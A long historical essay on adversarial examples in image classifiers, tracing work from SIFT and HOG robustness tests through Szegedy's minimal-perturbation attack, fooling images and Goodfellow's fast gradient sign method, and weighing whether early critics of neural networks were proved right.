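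They then tested it on a task that should have been far easier, telling cars from planes. They rendered both from three-dimensional computer models, which let them control exactly how much the objects varied in position, size and orientation. Accuracy fell quickly as they added variation and eventually reached 50%, no better than guessing. Raising the number of training images per category from 100 to 1,530 improved accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points at one of the harder settings. The crude system had apparently done well on Caltech-101 by exploiting regularities in the photographs, such as backgrounds that tended to appear with particular objects.

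Six well-known researchers, including the neural network builder LeCun, the SIFT inventor Lowe, and Jitendra Malik, replied the same year in *Object Recognition, Computer Vision, and the Caltech 101*. They objected that readers new to the field would wrongly conclude that it had overlooked changes of position, scale and pose. Their objection was historically reasonable, since Pinto and his co-authors had shown only that their own straw-man model failed. According to a later paper from Pinto's group, the reply also led people to expect that many existing features would cope "fairly well" with simple synthetic tests.

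*Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks* (2011), by Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues, tested that expectation. It compared five leading kinds of feature with the V1-like system and raw pixels. The five included SIFT on a regular grid, a version with visual words, and one based on HOG. The researchers first checked that their own versions of these features matched the published scores on Caltech-101. They then placed cars and planes on unrelated photographs of natural scenes and varied the objects' position, size and rotation together. At the middle setting of variation, the objects turned by up to 45 degrees, both in the plane of the picture and in depth.

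Most of the features did no better than the V1-like system, and some did worse than raw pixels. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers used new images, tripled the training set or switched to animals and boats. One method, Geometric Blur, did very well on a plain black background but very badly on natural scenes. PHOW, the version with visual words, was reasonably good at telling cars from planes but no better than raw pixels at telling two faces apart. In a related study, *Human versus machine*, Pinto, Majaj and colleagues (2010) found that such features performed much worse than people and made different kinds of mistakes.

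SIFT's poor result is not very surprising, because much of its tolerance came from Lowe's search for keypoints, which the version in this test left out. This version described patches of one fixed size on a fixed grid and joined the descriptions end to end, so when a car moved across the picture, its measurements appeared in different places in the list.

The exception was Sparse Localized Features, which beat both baselines in all the main tests. It grew out of a model of the visual cortex that alternates filtering with pooling over several stages, and in that respect it resembles a convolutional network more than it resembles SIFT. But the study included no convolutional networks, so it doesn't show whether hand-designed features had more or less natural robustness than learned ones. It is evidence against the idea that hand-designed features had much natural robustness. Pinto and his colleagues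 acknowledged that their work was partly inspired by NORB, a photographic dataset that LeCun, Huang and Bottou had introduced in 2004 to test recognition across poses and lighting. Network researchers had therefore been running this kind of test for several years.

All these scores are averages over randomly chosen positions and angles. Nobody searched for the worst view of a particular car, let alone the worst pattern of pixels.

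### Different pictures with one HOG description

HOG has another kind of blind spot because it discards information. If a cell contains 64 pixels and its histogram records only nine edge directions, many arrangements of the pixels must produce the same histogram. This matters in practice if any of those arrangements look like different objects.

Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, showed that images that look different to people can have the same HOG description. They took a source image and a target image and gradually altered the target until it had the source's HOG description, while keeping its original appearance. They called the result an impostor. If the target is a dog and the source is a car, a person looking at the impostor sees a dog, but a classifier that receives only the HOG description has to give it the same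 label as the car because its input is identical. Retraining the classifier or replacing the SVM with a better one cannot fix this.

This is the closest thing before 2013 to an adversarial example for hand-designed features, and in one way it is stronger than a successful attack on a single classifier. But the method worked when the patches that HOG measures overlapped very little, and it succeeded less often as the overlap grew, because each pixel then had to fit several histograms at once. The pedestrian detector of Dalal and Triggs used overlapping blocks, so it may have been harder to fool. Preserving an image's general appearance is also a looser requirement than allowing only a small change to each pixel.

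Tatu and colleagues wanted to know what a HOG description captures, not how to defeat a detector, and they presented their work as a step towards a theory of how densely to sample an image. *HOGgles* (2013) seems to have been the first paper to reconstruct images from HOG descriptions alone, twenty-four years after Linden and Kindermann's paper on inverting networks.

### From one dataset to another

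Hand-designed pipelines could also fail on ordinary, unaltered photographs. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained standard systems to detect cars and people, using HOG with an SVM, and to classify images containing them, using visual words with an SVM. They trained each system on one collection of images and tested it on others. The systems did worse on the other collections than on the one they were trained on. Adding training images from other collections often lowered a system's score on test images from its original collection, although more training data usually helps.

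A classifier can overfit to a dataset by learning the habits of the people who assembled it, such as a preference for side views. Torralba and Efros complained that published papers made "virtually no effort" to compare performance across datasets. Without such comparisons, few researchers would have known how much of their accuracy came from learning these habits.

The result counts against the claim that hand-designed features had good natural robustness, since just switching from one set of ordinary photographs to another made them perform worse. It doesn't establish that neural networks would have performed better, since they can also overfit to a dataset.

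### Why nobody looked for the smallest harmful change

Network researchers had the clearest evidence of blind spots in networks. Linden and Kindermann could generate counterexamples at will. John Denker co-wrote the papers on tangent prop and on rubbish, and LeCun worked on both penalties against sensitivity. The skeptics mention none of this work in their surviving complaints. The vision researchers who were most careful about evidence had turned to datasets, as Forsyth did in 2006 and Efros in 2011.

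By 1992 the people who built neural networks had nearly everything they needed to discover adversarial examples, but no reason to look for them. They could calculate the gradient at the pixels, they had correctly classified digits to start from, and they could easily measure the distance between two images. A method counted as an improvement if it made fewer errors on new digits from the same source, so sensitivity mattered only as a cause of overfitting. Their main application also gave them little reason to imagine an opponent. Simard and colleagues were testing tangent prop on handwritten ZIP codes, which senders generally want the machine to read correctly.

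Vision researchers took their idea of a hard image from the physical world, where objects turn, light fades and other objects get in the way. A camera would almost never produce a faint pattern that nudges each of 150,000 pixel values in just the right direction to mislead a system, so researchers who wanted to know whether a system would work outdoors had no obvious reason to test one. Searching for such a pattern was also technically awkward in hand-designed pipelines, because converting image features into visual words blocks the gradient that would guide the search.

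## What the 2013 and 2014 experiments on networks found

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, says he found adversarial examples in 2011. He told Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, that he left the results unpublished while he and his manager planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", which he was "too lazy" to write. Wojciech Zaremba then suggested a joint paper on various odd properties of networks. Other contributors dropped out or held back their material, which left a paper mostly about adversarial examples. It appeared online on 21 December 2013.

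If Szegedy remembers the year correctly, he made his first adversarial examples before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, when most vision researchers still preferred hand-designed features. Publishing them then would have given skeptics of neural networks a much better argument than any they put in writing.

In a conference talk, *Adversarial attacks on machine learning systems*, Raj (2019) described a similar discovery at Carnegie Mellon University in the summer of 2013. A doctoral student, whom Raj calls "O", had written a program for training neural networks and noticed that its digit reader labelled a drawing of a monkey as a 2. Erasing the monkey's smile changed the label to 8. The student then used backpropagation to make small changes to the drawing automatically, and could get the network to label the monkey as any digit.

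Raj was speaking six years later and cited nothing written at the time, so his story can't establish who was first. He didn't claim to be first, and pointed out that spammers had been fooling email filters for years. The monkey also isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a monkey isn't a digit, so the network had no correct answer to give. The student had essentially repeated Linden and Kindermann's inversion from the late 1980s, with a penalty for moving away from the starting image. But the story suggests that anyone with a trained network and some curiosity could have found the effect.

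### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues began with an image x that a network classified correctly, and chose a wrong label l. They then looked for the shortest list of pixel changes, r, that would produce that label:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of the change, m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so that the result is still an image.

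The condition on the label makes this hard to solve directly. A small change to the pixels usually leaves the label as it was, which gives the search no direction to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with the network's loss, a number that falls smoothly as the outputs approach those for label l:

minimize c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c controls how heavily the search penalizes changes to the image. If c is very large, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and the label stays correct. If c is close to zero, the search can change the image by almost any amount. At some value in between, the change is just large enough to make the network switch to the wrong label. The researchers found this value by solving the problem repeatedly with different values of c. Their paper describes the goal as the smallest c that works,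 which seems to be a mistake, since a smaller c allows larger changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which uses the squared length of the change instead, describes the goal more clearly as finding the c that gives the closest adversarial example.

For each value of c, they used a standard optimization method called L-BFGS. Like inversion, it follows the gradient at the pixels, but it also uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can take longer and better-aimed steps. Their version was "box-constrained", meaning that it kept every pixel value between 0 and 1.

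This procedure finds the exact minimum if the loss is convex. A network's loss isn't convex, a property that worried critics of network training, so the search may stop at a change that works but isn't the smallest. The published distances may therefore make the networks look more robust than they were.

### Photographs, digits and random noise

Szegedy and colleagues tried the attack on AlexNet, on several small digit classifiers, and on a network that had learned its features from ten million YouTube images. They reported finding a close adversarial example for every network and every image they tried. They printed a random selection of the photographs altered to fool AlexNet, which labeled every one "ostrich".

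The researchers measured the size of a change by squaring the change at each pixel, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For 64 AlexNet examples, this measure averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. They magnified the differences tenfold to make them visible in print.

The digit experiments used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each classifier, Szegedy and colleagues measured the average change needed to make it misclassify every training digit.

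| Digit classifier | Error on unaltered test digits | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very heavy penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Network with features learned without labels | 1.9% | 0.086 |

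Fooling the two ordinary networks took about the same change as fooling the lightly penalized linear classifier, even though the networks made far fewer errors on unaltered digits. A heavy penalty more than doubled the change needed, but the resulting classifier misread one in five unaltered digits. On these figures, depth wasn't obviously the cause of the weakness. However, none of the classifiers in the table was convolutional. Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results for convolutional networks yet, so their evidence about such networks came from photographs, without comparable measurements.

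A change of 0.06 is about 15 steps, roughly nine times the average for AlexNet, and could be visible against a plain black background. The abstract's word "imperceptible" therefore suits the photographs better than the digits. The organizers of ICLR, the conference that had accepted the paper, wrote "almost imperceptible" when they named it runner-up for a prize for lasting influence (ICLR, 2024).

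As a control, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of digits, with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits became barely readable, but the classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. Crafted changes of about 0.06, a sixteenth of that size, reduced its accuracy to zero.

In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, gives the noise level as 0.1, which would make the contrast much weaker. The caption in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* gives it as 1. That figure is consistent with the paper's other results, in which noise of 0.3 made the two ordinary networks misread only 5% and 4.3% of the digits.

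The networks did very well on noise of this kind, which tests natural robustness, but every network failed on the crafted changes, which test worst-case robustness. A skeptic who tested networks for fragility in 2010 by adding noise to their inputs would probably have been reassured.

### Changes that fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by giving each classifier the images they had altered to fool the others. The changes computed for the network with 200 units per layer made the one with 100 units misread 20.3% of the digits. Changes computed for the smaller network made the larger one misread 6.6%. Random noise of 0.1, larger than either set of changes, caused no errors in either network.

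Some of the other transfer figures are less impressive than they look. The changes computed for the 100-unit network produced a 21.1% error rate in the heavily penalized linear classifier, but that classifier already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training digits.

A second experiment also varied the training images. The researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different numbers of units, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. For each network, they computed the smallest harmful changes to the test digits and tried them on the other two networks. They then repeated the test after enlarging every change to 0.1 without altering its direction.

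| Change to the test digits | Size | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Computed for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Computed for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Computed for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
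| Computed for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size, few of the changes transferred to a network trained on different data. Its error rate on the digits rose only modestly, from about 2% without any attack to 5.9%. This is expected, because the smallest possible change takes an image just across one network's boundary, and a network whose boundary lies slightly further out still gives the correct answer. Larger changes raised the error rates to between 22% and 50% for networks trained on the other half of the training data, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size.

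Networks with different designs and starting weights therefore had overlapping weaknesses, which are hard to blame on the unreliable training that critics complained about. The results also count against simple overfitting, because networks A and C shared no training images.

These results don't rule out the kind of overfitting to a dataset that worried Torralba and Efros. Both halves of the training data came from MNIST, where the digits were scanned and centred in the same way, so networks trained on either half could have learned the same quirks of the dataset. Testing for this would have required a network trained on digits from another source.

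### A puzzle about good test scores

Szegedy and colleagues were surprised that such sensitive networks did so well on new images. They wrote that the existence of adversarial examples "appears to be in contradiction with the network's ability to achieve high generalization performance". They had expected a network that classified an image correctly to give the same answer for almost identical images, and noted that such smoothness is usually a safe assumption in computer vision. Many kernel methods depend on it, including a type of SVM popular with the skeptics, which classifies an image by its similarity to stored examples.

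The paper implied that SVMs might not share the problem, but its experiments included no kernel SVM. Shalizi told his reading group in November 2014 that someone should try the attack on one, apparently unaware that Biggio and colleagues had attacked SVMs in 2013.

Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation by comparing adversarial examples to the rational numbers. There are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number, but a number picked at random has zero probability of being rational. Adversarial examples might likewise lie close to almost every image but be so improbable that a test set never includes one. Both findings could then be true, since a test score is only an average, as Martin Azizyan, a member of Shalizi's group, also pointed out.

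The comparison with rational numbers can't be exact, because a network's outputs change continuously with the pixels. If it gives an altered image the wrong label, it also gives that label to all sufficiently similar images. The transfer experiment suggests that these regions of mislabeled images are fairly large, at least in some directions. When the researchers enlarged each change to 0.1, the network it was designed to fool still misread every digit. If the errors were in tiny, isolated pockets, the larger changes might have led back to correct answers. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that the errors arise because the networks are nearly linear.

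Shalizi found the result less paradoxical. Even ten million training images leave large gaps around every image, and training a network to perform well on average doesn't make it behave smoothly in those gaps. In that sense, he wrote, "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do". His point applies to any classifier trained this way, including an SVM, unless something else in its design forces it to be smooth.

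Szegedy and colleagues also found that random combinations of units in a network's upper layers seemed just as meaningful as single units, which researchers had been interpreting by looking at what they responded to. This gave some support to skeptics who complained that nobody could say what a network had learned, since one of the main ways of finding out appeared unreliable. Shalizi thought that the interpretations of single units and the paper's criticism of them shared a weakness, because people are very good at seeing a theme in a random collection.

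### How far each layer can stretch a change

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to measure instability directly from AlexNet's weights. They used the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Layer k has Lipschitz constant Lₖ if, for every input x and every change r,

‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

where φₖ(x) is the layer's output. If a layer has a constant of 3, for example, two inputs that differ by a length of 1 can't produce outputs that differ by more than 3. The next layer can stretch that difference again, so a bound for the whole network is the product L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

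For each layer, the researchers calculated the most that its weights could stretch any input, which is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. Neither replacing negative outputs with zero nor pooling can increase a difference. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its last three layers. Even the first layer can nearly triple the length of a change, so the researchers concluded that instability could begin there.

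Multiplying the eight figures gives about 790,000, before any allowance for contrast normalization. An average AlexNet attack, spread over 150,528 pixel values, has a length of about 2.5, so the bound would allow the output to move by about two million. But it would allow the same movement for random noise of that length, so it can't explain the main experimental finding that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Reaching the full product would also require each layer to turn the change it stretches most into the change the next layer stretches most.

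Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, and that the bounds don't explain transfer. Shalizi added that a Lipschitz constant covers every possible input, while the attacks stay close to particular photographs. A network's output might change sharply around inputs that look like static and hardly at all around any real picture, and its Lipschitz constant would still be large. He called the explanation "not very persuasive", which seems right. A small enough bound would be more useful, because it would guarantee that no small change could alter a confident answer.

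They suggested penalizing the bounds during training, and they had already tried training on adversarial examples. A small digit-recognition network trained on a constantly refreshed pool of these examples had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary training with a penalty on the weights and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also attacked the outputs of the network's intermediate layers. Goodfellow and colleagues later called this training impractical because the search for each new example took so much computation.

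Like the Bell Labs researchers in 1991, Szegedy and colleagues reported the benefit as fewer errors on ordinary digits. They didn't say whether the retrained network was harder to attack.

### Unrecognizable images with high confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune looked for images that meant nothing to a person but that a network would label with high confidence.

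A network's "confidence" in a label is the percentage that label gets from softmax, the network's last step, which turns the scores for all the labels into positive numbers that add up to 100%. With 1,000 labels, a score 16 points above all the others is enough for 99.99% confidence, whether or not the image shows anything on the list. These networks had no label for "none of these", the same problem that Bromley and Denker had tried to solve with rubbish images.

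Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the improvements. For each label, the program stored the image that had received the network's highest confidence so far. It then repeatedly picked a stored image, altered it at random, and ran it through the network. If the new image received higher confidence for any label than the one stored there, it replaced that image. This search uses only the network's outputs and doesn't require gradients.

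In one version, the program started from random noise and changed individual pixels. In the other, it changed a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Such formulas tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

Both versions soon produced images that looked nothing like digits but that a convolutional digit reader with an error rate of 0.94% classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also tried AlexNet, because they thought a network trained on 1.3 million photographs might be harder to fool than one trained on 60,000 digits. The results partly supported this. After 20,000 rounds of changing single pixels, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only 21.59%, although 45 labels had images that scored at least 99%. With patterned images, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs.

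They had hoped to produce recognizable images and hadn't set out to fool the network. Their hope was reasonable because visitors to the website PicBreeder had bred recognizable pictures with the same kind of formula, and AlexNet often labelled those sensibly. The variety of the images also surprised them. Szegedy and colleagues had switched labels by making invisible changes to images, so the program might have produced nearly the same picture for every label.

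Many of the pictures made some sense once a person knew the label. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated pattern, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They inferred that the network relied more on parts and textures than on an object's overall shape.

These images also transferred between networks to some extent. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance, but both had at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to about 20%.

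Retraining had mixed results. Adding the fooling images to the digit reader's training set under an eleventh label didn't help, even after 15 rounds. With AlexNet, the same approach reduced the median confidence of new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 PicBreeder pictures in the "fooling" category, although people could recognize what those pictures showed. It had apparently learned to detect the style of images the formula produced, so its success is weak evidence that retraining would work against fooling images made in some other way.

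The fooling images don't test worst-case robustness as defined for adversarial examples, because there is no correctly labelled original and no limit on the change. They are closer to evidence of overfitting to a dataset, since a network can learn to associate blue water with starfish just as it can with boats. The tank story is the skeptics' complaint that most resembles this, so the fooling images support the skeptics more than the 2013 experiments do.

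Nguyen and colleagues attributed the problem mainly to the way these classifiers divide all possible images among their categories. The region for "starfish" can be vastly larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish, so an image deep inside the region can receive a very high score without resembling any of those photographs. They thought a model that also learned how probable each image was might distinguish these images from real photographs, but such models couldn't yet handle ImageNet photographs. Their explanation implies that fooling images should exist for SVMs too. They didn't test an SVM, though Shalizi thought the experiment would be straightforward.

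## The claim of vindication and the theory used to answer it

Szegedy and colleagues had fooled linear classifiers as well as networks, but most people who heard about their work heard only about the networks. In 2014 KDnuggets, a website about data science, published *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* by Ran Bi, a master's student at New York University. Bi wrote that the researchers had found "this flaw in almost every deep neural network", and worried about such blind spots in systems for policing or banking. The article doesn't compare networks with any other method, and it doesn't mention the earlier skeptics of networks, let alone claim that they had been right.

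### Who claimed that earlier critics were right?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made roughly this argument in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). One of the paper's ten concerns about deep learning is that networks are "easily fooled". Marcus thinks Szegedy and colleagues were perhaps the first to notice this in deep networks, but he adds that Pinker and Prince pointed out similar problems in earlier networks in 1988. Those networks learned the past tenses of English verbs and came up with "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".

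Marcus also connects fooling to experiments he ran in 1997. He taught small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, training them only on even numbers. The networks could copy some even numbers they hadn't seen but failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example. He argues that networks do well close to their training data and fail further from it, and that their vulnerability to fooling can be seen as an extension of this.

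The mechanism makes the connection plausible. The training numbers were all even, and even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the input for the last digit was always off during training. Backpropagation adjusts a connection in proportion to the signal passing through it, so it never adjusted the connections from that input. Similarly, if no training photograph contains a certain faint pattern, training may do little to control how a network responds to it. But the 1997 experiments gave no reason to expect trouble from tiny changes. Turning 14 into 15 switches an input fully on and changes the right answer, whereas Szegedy and colleagues changed the pixels in AlexNet's input images by less than two steps on average, which left the right answer the same.

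Even if Marcus, Pinker and Prince deserve credit for a warning, the vision researchers who preferred SIFT can't share that credit. The earlier warnings were about language and cognition, and Marcus wants to combine deep learning with other tools, not return to hand-designed features. He calls deep learning "a valuable tool" for perceptual classification when there is plenty of data. He also accepts that experts avoid poor solutions in training "to reasonably good effect", so he gives little weight to that problem, which was the skeptics' best-documented complaint.

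Criticism from within computer vision was even less favourable to the old methods. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, say they spend half their time criticizing networks and the other half defending them. They write that any vision algorithm can be attacked and that "it would be much easier to successfully attack most other vision algorithms". They cite no experiment, so this is only an informed opinion, but it contradicts any claim that the skeptics' alternative was safer.

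Yuille and Liu consider networks' dependence on context a more serious problem. When researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, a network labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird. Presumably its training photographs had shown people holding guitars and birds in jungles. In another test, a network's score for detecting a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the camera angle. These failures resemble the tank story much more than adversarial examples do, so the skeptics have a better case here. But older methods also relied on context. Yuille and Liu recall that fish were easy to detect in Caltech-101 because no other objects had water behind them.

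Other critics only describe the weakness. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, reports that the findings made networks' intelligence seem "alien" and "brittle". *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017) calls networks black boxes that are hard to diagnose, but concedes that the more structured models it favours can't yet compete with them.

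### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that networks had the flaw but denied that it was peculiar to them. Their explanation starts with a linear classifier that takes raw pixels as input and computes the score **w** · **x** + b. Suppose an attacker may move each pixel value by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. We can write this change as **η** = ε sign(**w**). The score then rises by

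**w** · **η** = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

Andrej Karpathy gives a small example in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015), with ten inputs and no constant term:

| Input | Weight | Input × weight | Altered input | Altered input × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
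| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −4 | 1 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Score** | | **−3** | | **2** |

Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results gives a score of −3, which the classifier converts to a 5% probability that the input belongs to category 1. Raising each input by 0.5 if its weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.5 if its weight is negative, adds 0.5 to the score ten times, so the score rises to 2 and the probability to 88%.

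A change of 0.5 isn't small compared with these inputs, but a photograph has far more inputs. Suppose the average weight is 0.01 and the attacker moves every pixel value by one step, or 1/255 of the full range. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the score moves by about 0.03. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, it moves by about 5.9, enough to raise a probability from 5% to about 95%. Image files round each value to a whole step, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier's output shouldn't depend on differences too small for the file to record. In a linear classifier, however, such differences can add up to a large change in the score if enough of them push it in the same direction.

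This comparison assumes that the average size of the weights stays the same as the number of pixels grows, which needn't be true. Suppose we enlarge a picture by replacing every pixel with four copies of itself. A classifier can produce the same scores by giving each copy a quarter of the original pixel's weight. It now has four times as many weights, but their sizes add up to the same total, so the attacker needs the same ε. Extra pixels help an attacker only if the classifier puts weight on the fine detail they add, so the explanation depends on what classifiers learn as well as on the size of the image.

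### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that although deep networks aren't linear, designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. A common kind of unit, for example, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the whole network behaves roughly like a linear classifier on images very similar to a given photograph, an attack designed for linear classifiers should work on the network too.

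They called this attack the fast gradient sign method. It computes

**η** = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where J is the error that training tries to reduce, θ stands for the network's weights, and y is the correct label. Backpropagation finds the gradient ∇ₓJ in a single pass, and the attacker then moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction increases the error. Szegedy and colleagues had needed a long search for each image. For a linear classifier with two categories, the single step is the most damaging change possible within the budget.

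In the best-known example, a network called GoogLeNet labels a photograph as a panda with about 60% confidence, then labels it as a gibbon with 99% confidence after a change nobody can see. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change disappears when a computer rounds the pixel values to whole steps. The researchers had given the network the unrounded values. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would have rounded them and undone the attack.

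Their main comparison used MNIST digits. The shallow softmax classifier computes one linear score for each digit and converts the scores to percentages. The maxout network has hidden layers whose units each compute several weighted sums and pass on the largest.

| Classifier | Images | Budget | Errors under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two categories | Handwritten 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | Not reported |
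| Shallow softmax | Ten handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | Ten handwritten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | Small colour photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The two-category classifier misread only 1.6% of the digits before the attack. Under attack, the shallow softmax classifier did worse than the maxout network, although the network was more confident in its mistakes. This is good evidence that a classifier can have the weakness without being deep. It is weaker evidence that depth protects against it, because the attack takes a single straight step, which suits a linear classifier better than a network whose gradient changes along the way.

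A budget of 0.25 is also large, at about 64 of the 255 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits. But people can see the changes, and these error rates don't show whether a shallow classifier and a network would both fail at the same, much smaller budget.

### Testing the linear account on networks

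If networks are nearly linear, their scores should change in nearly straight lines as an attacker moves an image further in one direction. Goodfellow and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted the ten class scores for an image of a 4 against ε, the size of the change. The wrong labels also persisted over a wide range of ε, which is further evidence against the comparison to rational numbers.

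The linear account may also explain transfer. If networks trained for the same task resemble the same linear classifier, a change that fools one will tend to push the others toward the same error. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by giving images altered to fool the maxout network to the shallow softmax classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to images close to a stored pattern.

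Some of this agreement might have nothing to do with linearity. A 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so two very different classifiers that misclassify the same altered 4 may both label it a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the errors that models share.

They also tested whether each network has its own quirks, which would fit the skeptics' complaint that training might stop at a poor solution. If so, averaging several networks should help. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The average still misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted all twelve networks, and 87.9% when it targeted only one. Like transfer, this is evidence against the idea that bad luck in training is to blame.

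The skeptics had valued convex training because it always finds the best solution. Goodfellow and colleagues drew almost the opposite lesson about training: "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." A linear SVM is trained this way, but its score is linear, so it can't stay constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. A network with a hidden layer can, in principle, represent a function that does both. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore called the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided".

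This reply works better against linear SVMs than against SVMs in general. An SVM that measures similarity to stored examples can also represent very flexible functions, and its training problem is still convex, so the skeptics could have both flexibility and a training guarantee.

The argument by Goodfellow and colleagues means that skeptics can't offer linear models as a safer alternative, but it gives no reason to trust neural networks more. They compared modern classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it, and wrote that one might reasonably conclude that the kinds of model in use were "intrinsically flawed".

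### A goldfish classifier with 3% accuracy

Karpathy tried the argument on photographs. He shrank the 1.2 million ImageNet training images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear classifier directly on the 12,288 colour values, with one set of weights for each of the 1,000 categories. To make it label another photograph a goldfish, he added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the image. The label changed, although the picture looked much the same. He wrote that the results were "not a 'flaw' in Deep Learning".

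Karpathy's linear classifier, however, chose the right label for only about 3% of photographs. That is thirty times better than guessing, but the puzzle in 2013 was why accurate networks failed. He showed that an attacker can steer a linear classifier's answers, which supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't establish that an accurate classifier of another kind would have the same weakness.

When he penalized large weights heavily, they formed smooth, blurry patterns, and he had to change the photographs noticeably to fool the classifier. But its accuracy was only 1.6%. With a very light penalty, the weights looked like noise, accuracy was 2.8%, and invisible changes produced wrong answers with 100% confidence. This fits the enlarged-picture example, in which extra pixels make a classifier easier to fool only when it relies on fine detail.

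Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, gave the broadest version of the reply in *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws*. He complained that blog posts and other coverage had sensationalized the findings, and argued that nearly all learning algorithms have the same weakness. Someone could fool a linear classifier with thousands of features by setting one of them to an extreme value. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, could change its output when a single feature changes.

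These examples show that attacks exist, but they give little evidence of how small an attack can be. Lipton recognized the difference, noting that pixels, unlike many other features, can take only a limited range of values. His argument does count against the view that mathematical guarantees offer protection, since the simpler models he discussed have such guarantees.

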